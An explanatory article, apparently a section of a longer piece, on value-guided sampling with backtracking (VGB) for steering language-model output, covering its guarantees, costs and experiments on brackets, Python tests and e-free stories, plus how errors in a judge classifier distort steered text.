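With a yes-or-no judgement, a late forecast leads to outright failure. In the toy model with three letters, it would let the sampler write c a third of the time. After c, every candidate would have an estimate of zero, so the sampler would have nothing to choose.

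Some errors distort the variety of texts, and others cause failed texts. If an estimate is too low but above zero, the sampler writes some good texts too rarely, and an estimate of zero rules them out. Neither error lowers the success rate. If the estimate is above zero for a prefix that can't lead to a good text, the sampler can enter a dead end. A program that can check finished texts exactly will detect this and start again, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't produce a bad text. If the program has only the learned estimate to judge finished texts, bad ones get through.

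### VGB: a sampler that can delete tokens

A late forecast can't help choose the next token, but it shows whether the previous one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking). VGB generalises Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which uses rough counts of a problem's solutions to sample those solutions nearly uniformly.

VGB moves between prefixes. At each step, it either appends a token or deletes the latest one, according to these weights:

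- appending a token: p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token)
- deleting the latest token: R(prefix)

The program rescales the weights to add up to 1 and draws a move. It can't delete anything from the prompt or append anything to a finished text. In the version used in the proofs, the walk also stays where it is half the time, because otherwise it would alternate between odd and even lengths and its distribution would never settle.

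VGB corrects errors because an estimate that is too high makes the sampler enter a prefix too often, but also makes it leave too often. Consider a prefix and the same prefix with one more token. Suppose the walk starts a move from each prefix in proportion to the base model's probability for it times the sum of its weights. The rate of moves that append the token is then

p(prefix) · p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token) = p(prefix + token) · R(prefix + token),

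and the rate of moves that delete it again is also p(prefix + token) · R(prefix + token). The two flows balance for every pair of neighbours, so these proportions never change. A finished text has only one possible move, a deletion with weight R(text). In the long run, the walk therefore visits each finished text in proportion to p(text) · R(text). If R is exact for finished texts, this is the correct distribution, whatever the estimates for unfinished ones.

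The experiments below use a quicker version that stops at the first finished text. The film example shows how the two versions differ. Suppose the estimate after "not" is 0.8 instead of 0.4 and all the other estimates are correct. From "not", the weight for deleting is 0.8 and the weight for adding "bad" is 0.4, so two out of three visits to "not" end in a deletion, compared with half of the visits to "great" and "dull".

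| Finished text | Correct | Ordinary steering | VGB, first finished text | VGB, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.408 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.408 |
| great fun | 0.551 | 0.391 | 0.485 | 0.551 |
| dull at first | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.041 |

Stopping early removes somewhat more than half of the error here. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the results, but they do not determine the size of the effect.

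### What the guarantee costs and assumes

With exact forecasts, the averaging property makes the weights for appending add up to R(prefix), which is also the weight for deleting, so VGB deletes a token half the time. The text is equally likely to grow or shrink at each step, and it takes about L² steps to reach a length of L. A text of 1,000 tokens would need about a million steps instead of 1,000. Appending and deleting whole blocks of tokens, which the theory allows, can reduce this. With ten blocks of 100 tokens, L is 10.

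The main theorem assumes that the program can judge finished texts exactly and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. After a number of steps on the order of

L² · (1 + ε)⁴ · ln(1/tolerance),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the finished texts have the correct distribution to within the chosen tolerance. Larger errors in the forecast only make the walk slower. If every estimate may be wrong by a factor of 2, the limit on the number of steps is 16 times as high as for exact estimates. Both counterexamples satisfy the assumption once the program can judge finished texts, so VGB would repair both.

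If the walk runs out of steps at an unfinished text, the program has to start again. The theorem guarantees that the chance of ending on a finished text is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)L), so the total computation grows with L³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at finished texts would reduce this to L², and suspect that methods of this kind can't do much better.

A trained network may struggle to keep every estimate within a limit, so a second theorem requires only that R/g and g/R be close to 1 on average over the prefixes that the correct sampler would write. It doesn't need exact judgements either, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 tokens, an average error of 10 per cent and an allowance of 10 per cent for exceptions, it guarantees that VGB makes the remaining 90 per cent of the correct distribution rarer by a factor of at most about 58,000. The number of steps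 in the theorem grows with L⁵, so doubling the length multiplies it by 32. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise these figures. The theorem shows that the damage need not grow exponentially with length, but it doesn't help in choosing settings.

Training on rollouts makes a forecast accurate for texts the base model usually writes, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their example, the base model writes random bits, and only texts whose first half is all zeros have any weight. One of these texts has so much weight that it makes up more than half of the correct distribution. The base model almost never writes that many opening zeros, so an estimate that overlooks this text is still almost perfect on average over the base model's texts. But the estimate doesn't distinguish the text from billions of others, so no sampler that relies on it can find the text reliably.

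If the errors are small relative to the prompt's success rate, with no estimate wrong by more than ε · g(prompt), adding that amount to every estimate satisfies the assumption of the second theorem. Every estimate is then slightly too high instead of sometimes much too low. This correction requires a rough value for g(prompt), which a program can get from rollouts unless success is extremely rare.

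### Balanced brackets

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested VGB with small trained networks on the three-letter task. Both VGB and ordinary steering used an exact judgement of finished texts, so all the texts they produced were good, but VGB came closer to the correct distribution. Its advantage increased with text length over the tested range of 5 to 10 letters.

They also built a task in which the forecast is naturally late. The base model writes random bits in groups of four or five, and the last bit of each group shows whether the others contain an odd or even number of ones. A text is good if all these last bits are zero. The earlier bits in a group determine the last one, but a network takes much longer to learn this than to recognise a wrong last bit. Until it does, ordinary steering has to guess once per group, and it gets eight groups right once in 256 attempts on average. VGB can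 delete the wrong bit and try again. During this phase of training, VGB found good texts in less running time than ordinary steering, and its lead grew with the length of the text.

The next test used a language model trained from scratch to write balanced strings of round and square brackets. Square brackets made up 80 per cent of its training data, so it was bad at completing a 16-bracket opening of only round ones. None of the methods could check finished strings, so errors in the forecast could produce wrong answers. The table is based on 3,000 completions per method. A step is one move for VGB and one generated token for the others.

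| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Different correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Sampling from 32 candidate blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB is the only method in the table that is more than 90 per cent accurate and produces as much variety as ordinary steering. Always keeping the best candidate is slightly more accurate but produces only 18 different texts. The momentum version of VGB, which is less likely to reverse direction, needs much less computation and loses only a little variety. Deletion can help well before the end of a text. In one test, ordinary steering most often made its first mistake at tokens 4, 5, 6 and 8 of 17, and the average estimate fell soon afterwards.

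Raising accuracy from 58 to 93 per cent took VGB 23 times as many steps. Balanced brackets are easy to check, so a program could instead repeat ordinary steering until a string passes, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB's accuracy is therefore useful mainly when no reliable check exists. If there is a reliable check, the reason to use VGB is to get different texts in the right proportions.

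Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 unusual openings, this time with exact checks of finished strings. They measured error by comparing the positions of opening brackets with those in correct samples. The average error was 0.39 for ordinary steering and 0.25 for VGB, and VGB had the lower error for every opening. The momentum version is faster than VGB but was no more accurate than ordinary steering.

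However, whole-text rejection sampling avoids this error and needs no trained forecast. It took about 604 steps per text here, compared with 416 for VGB, and took fewer steps than VGB on two of the 12 openings. At success rates of 1 to 10 per cent, VGB therefore saves about a third of the steps but is still not exact. VGB's advantage should be much larger for rarer properties, but sampling the correct distribution for comparison then takes too much computation.

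### Python tests and a missing letter

In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test case for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and ordinary steering could both check their finished answers. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid answers at a time with correct samples. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for ordinary steering. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the evidence is moderate. The two methods were nearly equal in the types of items in the lists and in the share of distinct answers (37.4 and 37.0 per cent).

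Backtracking also helps only if the forecast is informative enough. The value network in this test used the average of the base model's activations over all the tokens written so far. When it used only the activations at the latest token, VGB was no longer more accurate than ordinary steering.

The last experiment, the 32-token story without the letter "e" from the first section, used a formula instead of a trained forecast. The estimate was zero for any prefix containing an "e" and otherwise α to the power of the number of tokens remaining. For ordinary steering, α cancels and the method reduces to masking tokens that contain an "e". Masking can force the model into odd spellings, as in one story that begins with Vicky, who "wants to buy two hamburgars".

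VGB deletes the latest token with probability α/(α + s), where s is the total base probability of the permitted next tokens. With α = 0.5, this is 36 per cent when s is 0.9 and 98 per cent when s is 0.01. VGB thus tends to backtrack from a word that the model is unlikely to finish without an "e", even though the estimate is the same for that word as for any other.

Over a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories as more coherent, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. Masking can also be slow if the program searches for permitted tokens by random sampling. In one 16-token text, the program reached a point where almost every likely continuation contained an "e", and it needed 148,251 steps to finish.

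### Keeping several texts in play

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Dang and colleagues used to correct for an inaccurate surrogate, can also recover from a bad token, because it develops several texts at once and others survive when one goes wrong. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that rewrites the endings of weak duplicates using sampled continuations. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues) uses short rollouts to estimate which partial solutions are worth keeping.

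Beam search, which always keeps the partial texts with the highest forecasts, can fail even when the forecasts are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random bits. When texts are 32 bits long, a text that starts with 1 always has a reward of about 0.00003. A text that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. That ending is so rare that the average reward after a 0 is only half as high as after a 1. Unless beam search keeps more than 32,000 texts, it drops every text that starts with 0 and ends up with a reward of about 0.00003. A sampler that weights texts by their reward gets a reward of 1 a third of the time.

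### When the judgement itself is wrong

All these remedies bring the text closer to p(text | good), where "good" means whatever the judge accepts. If the judge is wrong, a better forecast only makes the text meet the wrong standard more reliably.

Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's texts are good, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of the good texts and 5 per cent of the bad ones. It then accepts 0.95 per cent of all texts correctly and 4.95 per cent by mistake. With perfect forecasts, every steered text passes the judge, but only 16 per cent are good. Rejection sampling and VGB would give the same 16 per cent. If half of the base model's texts were good, 95 per cent of the steered texts would be good with the same judge. An error rate that looks harmless on a balanced test set can therefore leave mostly bad texts when good ones are rare.

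A trained judge's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. Meng and colleagues warn that their formality classifier may respond to superficial features, and that NADO may be adjusting the text to suit them. Words such as "hmm", "uh" and "gonna" can lower the formality score, and NADO tends to remove them. One of its translations has one fewer "uh" than the unsteered version, but still contains the phrase "you're your husband playing like in a band". In another, the only change is a capital letter at the start. Meng and colleagues treat the quality of the judge as a separate problem and leave it to future work.

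Errors in the forecast and errors in the judge need different tests. To find errors in the forecast, we can compare steered texts with rejection samples that the same judge has accepted, as Rohatgi and colleagues did with the brackets. That comparison can't reveal a bad judge, because both sets of texts have passed it. Testing the judge requires human readers or a classifier trained on other data. The separate classifier that scored formality for Yang and Klein is only a partial check, since it learned from the same collection as their predictor and could share some of its errors.
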